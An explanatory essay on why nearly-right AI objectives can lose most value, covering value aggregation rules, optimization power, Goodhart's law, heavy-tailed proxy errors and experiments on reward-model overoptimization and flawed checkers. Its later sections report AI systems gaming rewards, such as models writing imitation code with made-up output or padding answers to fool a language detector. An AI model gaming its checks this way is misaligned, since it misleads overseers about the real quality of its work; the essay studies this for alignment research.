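An objective that always counts more satisfaction as better can still lead to none. Suppose meals m and satisfaction q each run from 0 to 1, with m² + q² at most 1, and the AI maximizes m + q²/4. Raising satisfaction always raises this objective, but the first bit of satisfaction adds almost nothing, so the AI never gives up meals for it and chooses m = 1 and q = 0. The owners then get 1 instead of 1.41, a loss of 29 percent, if they value the sum of the two, and 0 instead of 0.5 if they value the product.

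This objective has the wrong shape. When true value is a product of its components, the first units of a scarce component matter most, but they count least in the AI's objective. A better test for this problem would be whether the AI gives up a lot of a plentiful component to get a little of one that is almost gone. Checking that it prefers more of each component would not reveal the problem.

The value of the worst frontier point depends on how strongly the components conflict. If all the components could reach their maximum at once, the frontier would be a single point, and every objective of this kind would be highest there. At the other extreme, Cross and colleagues draw a rhombus-shaped set of possible states in which one end of the frontier is also the worst possible state, so the AI can lose everything. They regard both extremes as unnatural.

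Naming every component therefore does not guarantee a better result than omitting one. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, an incomplete objective leads to a state on the frontier, so some complete objective leads to the same state. Every objective that omits a component pushes that component to its floor, but only some complete objectives push a component that low. Cross and colleagues prove that harmful complete objectives exist but do not estimate how common they are. The loss was only 2 percent when true value was the product of two square roots and the AI's objective had the same form with slightly wrong weights.

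### How components combine

How much total value is lost when one component is at its minimum depends on the rule that combines the components. Suppose there are ten components, each scoring 0.95 out of 1, and one falls to 0.05.

| Rule | All ten at 0.95 | One at 0.05 | Value lost by the fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.95 | 0.86 | 9% |
| Geometric mean (tenth root of the product) | 0.95 | 0.71 | 26% |
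| Harmonic mean | 0.95 | 0.34 | 64% |
| Minimum | 0.95 | 0.05 | 95% |
| Product | 0.60 | 0.03 | 95% |

Four of these rules belong to a family that raises each score to a power ρ, averages the results, and raises that average to the power 1/ρ. A ρ of 1 gives the ordinary average, and −1 gives the harmonic mean. The result approaches the geometric mean as ρ approaches zero, and the minimum as ρ goes to minus infinity. Components therefore become less substitutable gradually as ρ falls, but there is a sharp change at zero. If one component is missing entirely, some value remains when ρ is positive, but none remains when ρ is zero or negative. With ρ at 0.5, for example, nine components at 0.95 and one at 0 are still worth 0.77.

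The product is outside the family, but it equals the geometric mean raised to the tenth power. The two rules therefore rank every pair of definite futures in the same order, so comparing definite futures cannot settle which rule is right. They disagree about gambles, which determine how much value a future has on the scale used here. The future with one component at 0.05 is as good as a 71 percent chance of a perfect future, with extinction otherwise, under the geometric mean, but only a 3 percent chance under the product.

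If value is the product of its components, small errors in every component also compound. Ten components at 0.95 have a product of about 0.60, while their average, geometric mean and minimum are all 0.95. An AI that is slightly wrong about everything can therefore lose a large share of the value without neglecting any component.

### The future as a product of factors

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill in the *Better Futures* series, uses the product rule to explain how a single flaw could spoil an otherwise wonderful future. In its toy model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so each added factor halves the expected product. With five factors, the mean value is about 0.03. A future at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th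 percentile is worth 0.48.

The best feasible future, at the 99.99th percentile, is worth about 0.64 in this model, and only about 0.6 percent of futures reach half of that. This share depends heavily on the rule for combining the model's five random factors. With the geometric mean, about 35 percent of futures reach half the value of the best feasible one, and with a simple average, about 62 percent do.

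Moorhouse and MacAskill use examples to support treating value as a product of its components. A future of happy, free clones lacks diversity and could fall far short of the ideal, and so could a future of happy, diverse drones engineered for their work. A person whose life goes well in every respect except for chronic pain may have well-being closer to the median than to that of the best lives. Yudkowsky's minds without boredom or without subjective experience are extreme examples of the same pattern.

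These cases are good evidence that some human goods are complements. It is hard to believe that enough extra happiness could fully replace freedom, or that any amount of beauty could make up for having nobody to see it. Neth also argues that if each component were a party negotiating over fixed resources, a reasonable settlement would not leave all the unrepresented parties with nothing. The standard solution in bargaining theory, due to John Nash, maximizes the product of the parties' gains, so it gives every party something whenever possible.

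But "far short of the ideal" fits both 0.34 and 0.03, so the cases don't show that the product is the right rule. The gamble test counts against it, at least for single lives. If a person's well-being were the product of ten components, someone with nine at 0.95 and one at 0.05 because of severe chronic pain should be indifferent between that life and a 3 percent chance of a perfect one, with death otherwise. Few people would take the gamble even if the chance were several times higher. This objection is weaker if people cling to their own lives for reasons that have no bearing on how good a future is from an impartial point of view. But that reply also weakens the original example, which used judgments about a person's life to support a rule for futures.

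The scores are also hard to interpret. Variety has no natural unit, so the meaning of a score of 0.05 depends on the scale. If it means that almost everyone lives the same life, a severe penalty seems right. If it means 5 percent of all the variety a galaxy could hold, that might be far more than anyone could experience, and the penalty looks excessive. The same view can look like a product on one scale and a much more forgiving function on another. A plausible compromise is that people's most basic goods are complements up to some sufficient level and closer to substitutes above it. An AI that neglected one of these goods would then lose most of the value only if it pushed that good below the sufficient level. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, this happens to unnamed components unless the floor is at or above that level.

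### Are the factors independent?

The toy model also assumes that a society that gets one factor right is no more likely to get the others right. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, a summary of the essay, lists issues that a future society could get badly wrong, including the treatment of digital beings, the nature of well-being, the division of resources in space and the discount rate. A society that reasons carefully about one of these would probably reason carefully about the rest.

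Correlation between the factors makes a large difference. If a single random number sets all five factors, and each one is as uncertain as before, the mean value of the future rises from 0.03 to 0.17. The share of futures that reach half the value of the best feasible one rises from about 0.6 percent to 13 percent. Competition for resources has the opposite effect. With two factors, if a gain in one is an equal loss in the other, the mean product is 1/6, compared with 1/4 when they are independent.

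People may also aim at a good future instead of leaving it to chance. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), another essay in the series, notes that very few ways of shaping metal produce a flying machine, yet aircraft are common because engineers designed them to fly. The low numbers in the product model apply to a future that nobody steers toward what is best.

Independent random factors are a poor model of an AI with a nearly right objective, because the AI steers outcomes. It would push each component in its objective as high as the trade-offs allow, and each omitted component as low as the floor allows. With ten components and one omission, the likely result is nine high scores and one very low one, much like the last row of the table, where the product falls from 0.60 to 0.03. The AI would also repeat the same error wherever it acts. If different societies each neglected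 a different component, every component would still be present in at least some of them, but copies of a single AI would all neglect the same one.

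## Why can stronger optimization turn a small error into a large loss?

In the examples so far, the AI always reaches the outcome that its objective ranks highest. Real systems get only part of the way, and an error that does no harm in a weak system can dominate the behavior of a strong one. Cross and colleagues express this with a number k for optimization power. Before the AI acts, each outcome x has a starting probability p(x). In one simple model, an AI with objective U and power k changes the probability of x to

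p(x) × e^(k × U(x)) / Z

where Z is the sum of p × e^(k × U) over all outcomes, so that the new probabilities add up to 1. Physicists know this formula as the Boltzmann distribution. At k = 0, the AI changes nothing. As k rises, probability moves from outcomes with low ratings to outcomes with high ones, until nearly all of it is on the outcome with the highest rating.

In the example of the two railway switches, the AI is wrong only about the setting that makes the trains collide.

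| Setting of the two switches | True value | AI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and collide | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose that a collision has a starting probability of 1 percent and the other three settings have 33 percent each. The formula then gives these results:

| Optimization power k | Chance of a collision | AI's average rating | Average true value |
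|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| 5 | 3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 7% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| 20 | 18% | 0.92 | 0.73 |
| 50 | 82% | 0.98 | 0.16 |
| 100 | 99.9% | 1.00 | 0.001 |

At first, more optimization helps because the AI learns to avoid pointless turns. True value peaks when k is about 9 and then collapses. But the AI's average rating rises throughout, so an observer who tracked only the rating would see steady improvement.

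The AI rates the collision 0.1 higher than the best setting, so optimizing with strength k multiplies the odds of a collision relative to that setting by e^(0.1k). Those odds start at 1 to 33 and become even when k is about 35. If the collision's starting probability had been one in a million, the odds would become even when k is about 127. Rarity protects against weak optimizers, but making the collision ten thousand times rarer raises the required k less than fourfold, because that k grows only with the logarithm of the rarity.

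### Rare errors and thin spikes

Cross and colleagues ask how strict a test must be to exclude objectives like this one. They call an objective catastrophic if optimizing it drives expected true value to its lowest possible level as k grows without limit, regardless of the starting probabilities and which optimizer the AI uses. The Boltzmann formula describes one such optimizer.

In the finite model, which includes the railway example, the AI and people both rate outcomes from 0 to 1, and the test limits how many ratings may differ. If people rate no outcome a perfect 1, one disagreement can be enough for a catastrophe, because the AI could rate the worst outcome 1 and so rank it above all others. The test therefore excludes every catastrophic objective only if it requires the AI to agree with people about every outcome.

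Their continuous model describes the world by variables that each run from 0 to 1. This model produced the earlier result that an objective can rank the worst outcome highest even though it rarely differs from true value by more than a set tolerance. The proof builds such an objective from a copy of the true value function. With a tolerance of 0.02, it first raises every value below 0.01 to 0.01 and lowers every value above 0.99 to 0.99. It then adds a cone-shaped spike around the worst outcome that rises to 1 at its tip. The model requires every value function to span the whole range from 0 to 1, so the proof also adds a second cone elsewhere that goes down to 0.

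Outside the two cones, the functions differ by at most 0.01. The cones can be so thin that the test almost never samples a point inside them, so the average gap between the functions can be arbitrarily small. But the tip of the spike is now the only outcome with a rating of 1, and a strong enough optimizer ends up there. The 2ε guarantee doesn't help, because the objective is wrong by 1 there.

With a hundred variables, the spike doesn't have to be thin. A cone centered at the midpoint of every variable's range can reach almost to the ends of those ranges and still take up less than one part in 10^69 of the volume. Adding the worst outcome to the test would require the AI to rate that outcome correctly, but the spike could sit on another outcome that is almost as bad.

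Cross and colleagues don't claim that training tends to produce catastrophic objectives, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict test to be good ones. Estimating the likelihood of a catastrophic objective would require a probability for each objective that training might produce. Neural networks seem to favor simple functions, which is a reason to give simpler objectives a higher probability, but simplicity depends on the language used to describe a function. Cross and colleagues note that a suitable choice of language can make the probability of any given objective arbitrarily high or low. An estimate would need facts about how real training works, which their model leaves out.

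### Ceilings and plateaus

Every value function in these two models is bounded, so no outcome can be enormously better than a decent one. But the bound doesn't limit the share of value lost, which compares the AI's outcome with the best one. An AI that causes a collision loses everything whether or not value has a ceiling.

An objective can contain more errors without becoming catastrophic when many outcomes are perfect. Suppose people rate some outcomes a perfect 1, and true value takes at least three different levels. Cross and colleagues prove that in the finite model, a catastrophic objective must then be wrong about every perfect outcome and at least one more. Twenty switches have 1,048,576 settings. If 100,000 of them are perfect, a catastrophic objective has to be wrong about at least 100,001 settings, or 9.5 percent of them all, instead of just one.

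This is because an AI's rating can't go above 1 either. If the AI wrongly gives a collision a 1, the collision only ties with the 100,000 perfect settings. An AI that follows the Boltzmann formula and starts with equal probabilities would cause a collision about once in 100,000 choices. An AI that breaks ties unluckily could still choose the collision every time, but this objective isn't catastrophic by the strict definition, because other optimizers would do well with it.

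The protection disappears if the AI slightly underrates the perfect outcomes. The theorem about spikes holds for every continuous value function, including one with a wide plateau of perfect outcomes, because trimming lowers the whole plateau to 0.99 while the tip of the spike stays at 1. In that case the plateau only delays the loss. If an AI rates a bad outcome 0.01 above the plateau and starts with a one-in-a-million chance of reaching it, the odds of reaching it become even at a k of about 1,400. A wide plateau therefore protects fully only if the AI's objective rates everything on it equally and nothing else higher.

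### How much must a safe objective contain?

Marklund and colleagues ask how much information about people's values an objective must contain before a very capable AI can safely maximize it. They measure how close an objective is to true value by the number of bits of information it carries about true value, so a near miss carries many bits but not quite enough.

Marklund and colleagues define catastrophe by comparing two robots that have no knowledge of what people want. The first is controlled by an untrained neural network and has no knowledge of the world either. It falls over and lies there harmlessly, so the world keeps roughly its present value. The second is superintelligent, has complete knowledge of the world, and maximizes an arbitrary objective. It would rearrange the world into something nobody values. Marklund and colleagues set a safety threshold somewhere between these two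 outcomes and call any result below it catastrophic. An AI that maximized the exact opposite of human values would do far worse than the second robot, but their theorem doesn't require such an AI.

The theorem says that, to stay above the threshold, the objective must carry at least

D / A

bits about true value.

- D measures how far the threshold lies above the level that an arbitrary objective achieves. If that level is a tiny number ε, D is roughly the threshold times log₂(1/ε). It grows with the number of bits needed to pick out one safe outcome.
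- A is the attainability of the most attainable outcome. The attainability of an outcome is the chance that a capable AI could bring it about, averaged over the worlds the AI might turn out to be in.

Dividing by A matters because the designers don't know which outcomes will be possible. The AI goes down its ranking until it finds an outcome it can bring about. If each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the AI will typically pass over about a million outcomes before it finds one. The designers can't tell where it will stop, so the objective has to be right about all of them.

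Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and an arbitrary objective achieves one millionth. D is then about 9 bits. If even the most attainable outcome has a chance of only one in a billion, the objective needs at least 9 billion bits, or a little over a gigabyte. Developers train large language models on more text than that. For a coding agent that runs an energy grid, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one such outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of them.

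The terabyte figure is the weakest part of this estimate. The number of bits needed to pick out a safe outcome depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long each one takes to describe. If one outcome in a million is safe, picking one out takes about 20 bits, even if its full record takes up terabytes. The requirement reaches terabytes only if almost every detail of the record matters for safety. Picking out a good outcome therefore takes far fewer bits when the value function has a plateau of many good outcomes than when it has a single sharp peak.

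The theorem also assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent. An AI that learned one blackout is terrible would learn nothing about a blackout that starts a minute later. Marklund and colleagues partly relax this assumption by sorting outcomes into groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are still independent. The formula stays the same, except that A becomes the chance that the AI can reach some outcome in the most attainable group.

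They argue that this barely changes the conclusion, since similar outcomes are probably possible or impossible together, which would make a group no more attainable than any one of its members. If instead a group contained a million outcomes, each with an independent one-in-a-million chance of being possible, the AI would have a 63 percent chance of being able to reach at least one of them. Dividing by A would then multiply the requirement by only 1.6 instead of a million.

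Many of the groups of outcomes that people care about are very broad. A capable AI could avoid poisoning anyone in almost any world it might face, so the group "nobody is poisoned" is highly attainable, although each detailed history in it is not. This makes the requirement look much more manageable, provided that the AI sorts unfamiliar outcomes into groups as people would. The theorem is most worrying for strategies so strange that the training data didn't cover them and the designers didn't consider them.

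A further assumption is that what people value is unrelated to what is possible. This is unlikely to be quite true, because human tastes developed in a world with particular constraints, and it is hard to say how correcting for this would change the result.

### Four ways a proxy can fail

The pattern in the railway example, in which a proxy helps and then harms, is older than AI. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once policymakers use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms behind this effect.

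- In a regressional Goodhart effect, the proxy is the true goal plus noise. Choosing options with high scores also means choosing options with lucky noise, so their true value is lower than their scores suggest.
- In an extremal Goodhart effect, strong selection leads to conditions unlike those in which the proxy was accurate. For example, a straight line may fit a curve well over the observed range and badly outside it.
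- In a causal Goodhart effect, acting on the proxy breaks its link with the goal. Someone who builds enough windmills where a model predicts strong wind will change the wind.
- In an adversarial Goodhart effect, other people exploit the proxy. In a story about colonial India, which may not be true, the British authorities paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill.

An assistant that learned from users' ratings could suffer from all of these problems. Its ratings are noisy, and they come from ordinary conversations, which provide little evidence about an assistant that can change what people want. Such an assistant would also change the users who rate it, and sellers might learn to write product pages that get it to recommend their goods.

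Yudkowsky has long emphasized the extremal effect in his work on AI risk. *Unforeseen maximum* gives the example of an AI built to produce smiles. Its programmer expects it to make people happy, because that is the best way to produce smiles that the programmer has considered. The AI considers more options, including turning all the matter it can reach into molecular smiley faces. In a real case, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2009 that an AI should maximize how much better it gets at compressing its sensory data, which he thought would lead it to do science and make art. Yudkowsky replied that the AI would score higher by building a device that encrypts long strings of ones and zeros and then reveals the key.

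Large language models can show the same effect on a smaller scale. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, explains that an AI model's score from an automated evaluator tracks real quality early in training. Strong optimization later pushes the model toward kinds of output that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where superficial features determine the score.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example in which a model produces two answers 49 percent of the time each and a third 2 percent of the time. Their true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and the proxy rates them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Over the model's normal output, the proxy has a correlation of 0.88 with true value, but an optimizer that always picks the highest-rated answer picks the third, and average value falls from 0.74 to 0.4.

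### Why the tails of the error matter

Whether a noisy proxy eventually fails depends on how common very large errors are. An error has a light tail if extreme values become rare very quickly. In a normal distribution, for example, fewer than one in a hundred of the values at least four standard deviations above the mean are also at least five above it. An error has a heavy tail if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. For instance, if the chance of exceeding x is proportional to 1/x³, about half of the errors that exceed 4 also exceed 5.

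Suppose that a proxy is the sum of true value and an independent error, and that an option scores 10. If both parts follow a standard normal distribution, an even split of 5 and 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a split of 10 and 0, so options with high scores tend to have high true value. If both parts have heavy tails, with a probability density proportional to 1/(1 + |x|)⁴, the split of 10 and 0 is about 115 times as likely as the even split. A very high score then nearly always comes from one part alone. The essay *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* adds that if the error's tail is clearly the heavier of the two, that part is almost always the error.

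*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) analyzes cases where true value is bounded. In one case, true value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the error follows a power law. For illustration, if the error is always at least 0.05 and exceeds any larger x with probability (0.05/x)^2.5, the proxy has a correlation of 0.97 with true value.

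| Options kept, by score | Average true value |
|---|---|
| All | 0.50 |
| Top 18% | 0.90 |
| Top 8% | 0.94 |
| Top 0.4% | 0.82 |
| Top 1 in 4,000 | 0.64 |
| Top 1 in 75,000 | 0.55 |
| Top 1 in 500,000 | 0.52 |

Moderate selection almost doubles the average value, and extreme selection returns it to where it started. With the same true values but exponentially distributed errors averaging 0.1, the average value climbs to 0.90 and stays there. With normally distributed errors, it climbs to 1. El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough rule for power-law errors, which says that a proxy with a correlation of 0.99 may do harm if one keeps less than the top 14 percent. The rule is cautious, since the decline in the table starts later than the rule predicts.

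The contrast is starker when true value has no upper limit. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the error is independent of true value and has a light enough tail, stronger selection raises expected true value without limit. If the error has a heavy tail and true value has a much lighter one, expected true value returns to its starting level as selection strengthens.

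They find the same division in a common method of training language models, which rewards a model for high scores and penalizes it for behaving differently from the original model. If the scores have a heavy tail, the penalty can fail. A model that gives an answer with a score of 1,000 one percent of the time adds about 10 to its average score. This change in behavior incurs only a small penalty because extreme scores aren't very rare under the original model. The trained model can therefore get an enormous average score while its answers are no better than before.

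Falling back to the starting level is a serious loss only if that level is bad. For a language model, the starting level is the quality of the original model's ordinary answers, which may be quite good. For an AI that chooses among all possible arrangements of matter, it is the value of a typical arrangement, which is nothing. Marklund and colleagues' two baselines differ in the same way, because random behavior leaves today's world in place, while a capable AI pursuing a random goal does not.

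### When errors depend on value

If errors are independent of true value, choosing high scores is never worse on average than choosing at random. Real errors are rarely independent, and choosing high scores can then do worse than that. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of true value, but has a heavier tail where true value is lower. The most extreme scores then come from the worst options, and expected true value falls without limit as selection becomes stronger.

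Dependence between the error and true value can make optimization fail even when all the tails are light. In an example from Kwa and colleagues, true value follows a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for very good and very bad options, but for options within one standard deviation of average it has a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest scores come from mediocre options with large errors, so strong selection gains nothing. Judges who recognize excellent work but are easily confused about middling work would produce a proxy like this.

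*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) examines two kinds of dependence between true value and error. If the two together follow a normal distribution and value varies more than error, true value keeps rising as selection gets stronger, whatever their correlation. In another case, the error is heavy-tailed and tends to be larger when true value is lower, and true value falls to its minimum. A lighter tail makes it fall faster in that case, which is the opposite of the usual rule. The result therefore depends on which outcomes have the large errors as well as on how heavy the tail is.

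Feedback can create this kind of dependence. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm whose users gradually come to prefer whatever they have already seen. They scored 100,000 versions of the algorithm with a measure that underestimated this effect but still had a correlation of 0.8 with users' real satisfaction. The version with the highest score gave users a satisfaction of 986, while the best version would have given them 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't consider such a simple simulation compelling evidence, but it resembles the case of the flattering assistant, whose developers might also underestimate how much it changes its users.

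Since nobody can say in advance where a proxy will start to fail, *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues for a limit on how far developers optimize general-purpose AI. It argues that the harmful kind of Goodhart effect is plausibly the default, because the gap between a developer's intent and a model's behavior is unlikely to meet the narrow conditions for a good result. The mathematics better supports the weaker claim that the harmful kind can't be ruled out. Developers who don't know the shape of an error can't tell whether it is harmless or will cause collapse. The main reason for a limit is therefore that the loss might be irreversible.

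Kwa and colleagues tried to measure the tails directly by having a 7-billion-parameter reward model (a model trained to predict human ratings) score 16,000 texts from a language model. The scores roughly followed a normal distribution. A search for texts with unusually high scores found none above 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. A test on random strings of text gave less clear results. The evidence suggests that errors in these reward models have light tails, though a better search might still find extreme scores.

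If the errors were also independent of quality, more optimization should keep improving the answers. But other researchers have found that optimizing against small reward models eventually makes answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors aren't independent, because text that exploits a reward model's mistakes may also have features that people dislike.

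## Do experiments on AI systems show gradual loss or sudden collapse?

Nobody has a measure of true quality for human values, so researchers use a stand-in they can compute, such as a larger model's ratings, a simulator's scoring rule or the correct answer to an arithmetic problem. They then optimize a flawed version of the stand-in and track both scores. In some experiments the stand-in score declines slowly, in some it levels off, and in some it collapses completely. The share of cases that the flawed objective gets wrong at the start is a poor predictor of which will happen.

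### The rise and fall under a learned reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used these labels to train smaller reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers to a prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains the language model to give high-scoring answers more often.

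In both cases true quality rose and then fell. Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which expresses how far the model's answers have moved from their original distribution. If d is the square root of that divergence, the gain in true quality is about

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for RL.

Here α sets the early gain and β sets how quickly the reward model's errors erode it. The best-of-n curve is a parabola, so quality returns to its starting level at twice the distance at which it peaks. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n, so if quality peaked at the best of 100 answers, losing the whole gain would take the best of about 5 million. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it held up in a test with 60,000. The loss in this experiment is gradual, and anyone who could see true quality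 would have plenty of warning.

Larger reward models led to higher peaks and slower declines. Language models with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at nearly the same distance, so the larger one did not overoptimize faster.

Later work has mostly confirmed the curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the RL formula to methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on school math problems with known answers rises and then falls as best-of-n samples more answers.

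Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested how much additional data helps. They used a 70-billion-parameter model as the rater, trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, and selected the best of up to 8,192 answers. The peak true quality they could reach grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, though a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. In their theory, growth is slow because M comparisons carry information about at most 2M answers, and the best of many random draws improves very slowly as the number of draws increases. If every comparison is relevant to every prompt, five hundred times as much data raises the theoretical ceiling by only 37 percent. They found the peak by looking at the 70-billion-parameter model's scores, but developers have no such score for human values.

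Collecting fresh data during training can help more than collecting a larger batch once. By Gao and colleagues' RL formula, retraining the reward model ten times along the way would give 3.3 times the gain of a single reward model, measured at the distance where the single model's gain peaks. They warn that this can't hold for an unlimited number of retrainings. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) reports a test of retraining. Each update realigned the reward model, but when it had been trained only on numerical scores, over-optimization returned within 200 training steps every time. A reward model also trained on written feedback resisted over-optimization better.

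The rise and fall isn't inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* gives the example of a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists four possible curves: steady improvement, a rise then a fall, a fall then a rise, and immediate decline.

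*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes an immediate decline. A legal-reasoning model trained on a proxy for good legal writing began writing longer answers with more citations and jargon. Its accuracy on one test set fell from 50 percent after 15 training steps to 44 percent after 30 and 33 percent after 45, although the distribution of its answers had barely changed from the original. By the end of training, 141 of 320 answers on a larger test set had gone from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right.

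### Sudden drops in simulated agents

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) varied the agent's capability by training neural networks of different sizes on nine flawed objectives they had written. The objectives covered four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, setting pandemic restrictions, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. In five of the nine cases, true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of those it fell abruptly at a certain size.

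In one traffic task, a self-driving car has to merge onto a highway. The designers want short commutes, but the objective rewards a high average speed. Small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars a little. Larger networks learned to stop the car on the ramp so that the cars on the highway, which were far more numerous, never had to brake. Average speed went up, but so did the average commute time, because the passengers on the ramp never reached their destinations.

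The kind of error affected whether true reward fell as networks grew. It fell for only one of the four objectives that had the right components with the wrong weights, but for three of the four that measured the wrong thing or ignored something, such as the political cost of restrictions. It also fell for the ninth objective, which measured speed only near the merge. These results agree with the mathematics of misweighted and missing components, but nine hand-written cases are not many. One of the misweighted objectives, in the Atari game, was harmless as networks grew but did damage when training went on longer. In most of the tasks, the flawed objective and true reward had a strong positive correlation, so checking the correlation would not have revealed the failures.

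*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) studied much simpler environments, such as small grids and trees, where a computer can find the best behavior almost exactly. It used mixtures of a true reward and an unrelated reward, both drawn at random, as proxies. In 19.3 percent of 30,400 cases, true reward rose and then fell as optimization of the proxy increased. That percentage depends on the choice of mixtures, and it leaves out agents whose true reward climbs steadily to a mediocre level and stays there.

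The explanation is geometric. Each behavior can be described by how often the agent takes each action in each state. The possible behaviors form a solid with flat faces, and total reward is a linear function on it. An optimizer that increases the proxy reward starts inside the solid and moves in a straight line, and true reward also rises as long as the directions of the two rewards are less than 90 degrees apart. When the optimizer reaches a face, it has to move along it, and the new direction may reduce true reward.

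For example, suppose the possible behaviors are the points of a triangle where x and y are at least 0 and x + 2y is at most 2. True reward is y, and the proxy is x + y. An agent that starts at (0, 0) moves diagonally until it hits the sloping edge at (0.67, 0.67), then slides along the edge to (2, 0). During the slide, the proxy rises from 1.33 to 2 while true reward falls from 0.67 to 0. If the proxy is x + 3y instead, the agent hits the edge at (0.29, 0.86) and slides the other way to (0, 1), where true reward is highest.

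The agent changes direction when the proxy gives y exactly twice the weight of x. Fully optimizing x + 1.99y loses all the value, while fully optimizing x + 2.01y loses none. The loss therefore jumps as the objective changes, as it did in the earlier case of linear value. It grows gradually as optimization increases, which is why stopping early can help.

### Random errors and errors a model can exploit

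Most current evidence comes from language models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checkers, which compare an answer with the known solution or run a program's tests. Researchers can train a model with a deliberately flawed checker and grade it with a correct one. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) did this with sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756. Its two models, with 1.7 and 7 billion parameters, began with about 20 percent of answers right and reached about 90 percent when trained with a correct checker.

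When the checker made moderate numbers of random mistakes, training took longer but ended in nearly the same place, because the reward still favored right answers on average. If the checker accepts wrong answers with probability a and rejects right ones with probability b, a right answer earns 1 − b on average and a wrong one earns a. When a and b are both 0.3, a right answer earns 0.7 and a wrong one earns 0.3, so the gap is 40 percent of what it would be with a perfect checker, and it shrinks to zero when both reach 0.5.

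Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, found a similar tolerance in programming tasks. They reversed the checker's verdicts on all the answers to a prompt as a group. Reversing up to 20 percent of groups lowered scores by less than 1 point on average, and reversing 30 percent lowered them by about 2 points. Losses were large from 40 percent on. The researchers drew new errors each time, so the model could not learn to exploit a consistent mistake.

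When a checker makes the same mistake on every answer with a certain feature, however, the model can learn to produce that feature. Egashira and colleagues made the checker accept every answer that contained a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the model put it at the start and still mostly reasoned correctly, but nearly every answer earned full marks, so the model had little left to learn from. When the word was "python", the model wrote imitation code, made up the output and gave that output as its answer.

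*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of flawed checkers. The table draws on these studies, including the two above.

| Task | Flaw in the checker | Score, correct checker | Score, flawed checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Reverses verdicts on 40% of questions | 76% | 72% |
| Programming | Reverses verdicts on 30% of groups | 89% | 87% |
| Programming | A small language model guesses the test results | 90% (highest during training) | 70% (highest during training) |
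| Arithmetic | Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 86% | 64% |
| Arithmetic | Accepts anything containing "python" | 86% | 0.6% |

Egashira and colleagues traced the difference between the two words to how often the model used the phrase before training and whether its answers with the phrase were better or worse than its other answers. A common phrase linked to worse answers led to collapse. A phrase linked to better answers led to a plateau, even if it was rare at first. A rare phrase linked to worse answers disappeared and did no harm.

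The checker's initial error rate didn't predict the result. One checker accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one on either side, and training reached a plateau. Egashira and colleagues then halved the accepted range by limiting it to one side. The new checker made fewer mistakes at first, but the models ended up worse, apparently because it pushed them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. Another checker rejected every correct answer written in English, so it was wrong about nearly all correct answers at first, but it only delayed learning. One model switched to Chinese, and the other padded its answers with repeated English words, which caused the language detector to misclassify them.

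An objective that is nearly right on average may not stay so, because training changes which answers the model gives and so changes the average error. The flattering assistant's error is exploitable, since the assistant can produce flattery at any time. It might end up like the model that says "Certainly", flattering users while still helping them, or, if flattery replaces help, like the model that writes fake code.

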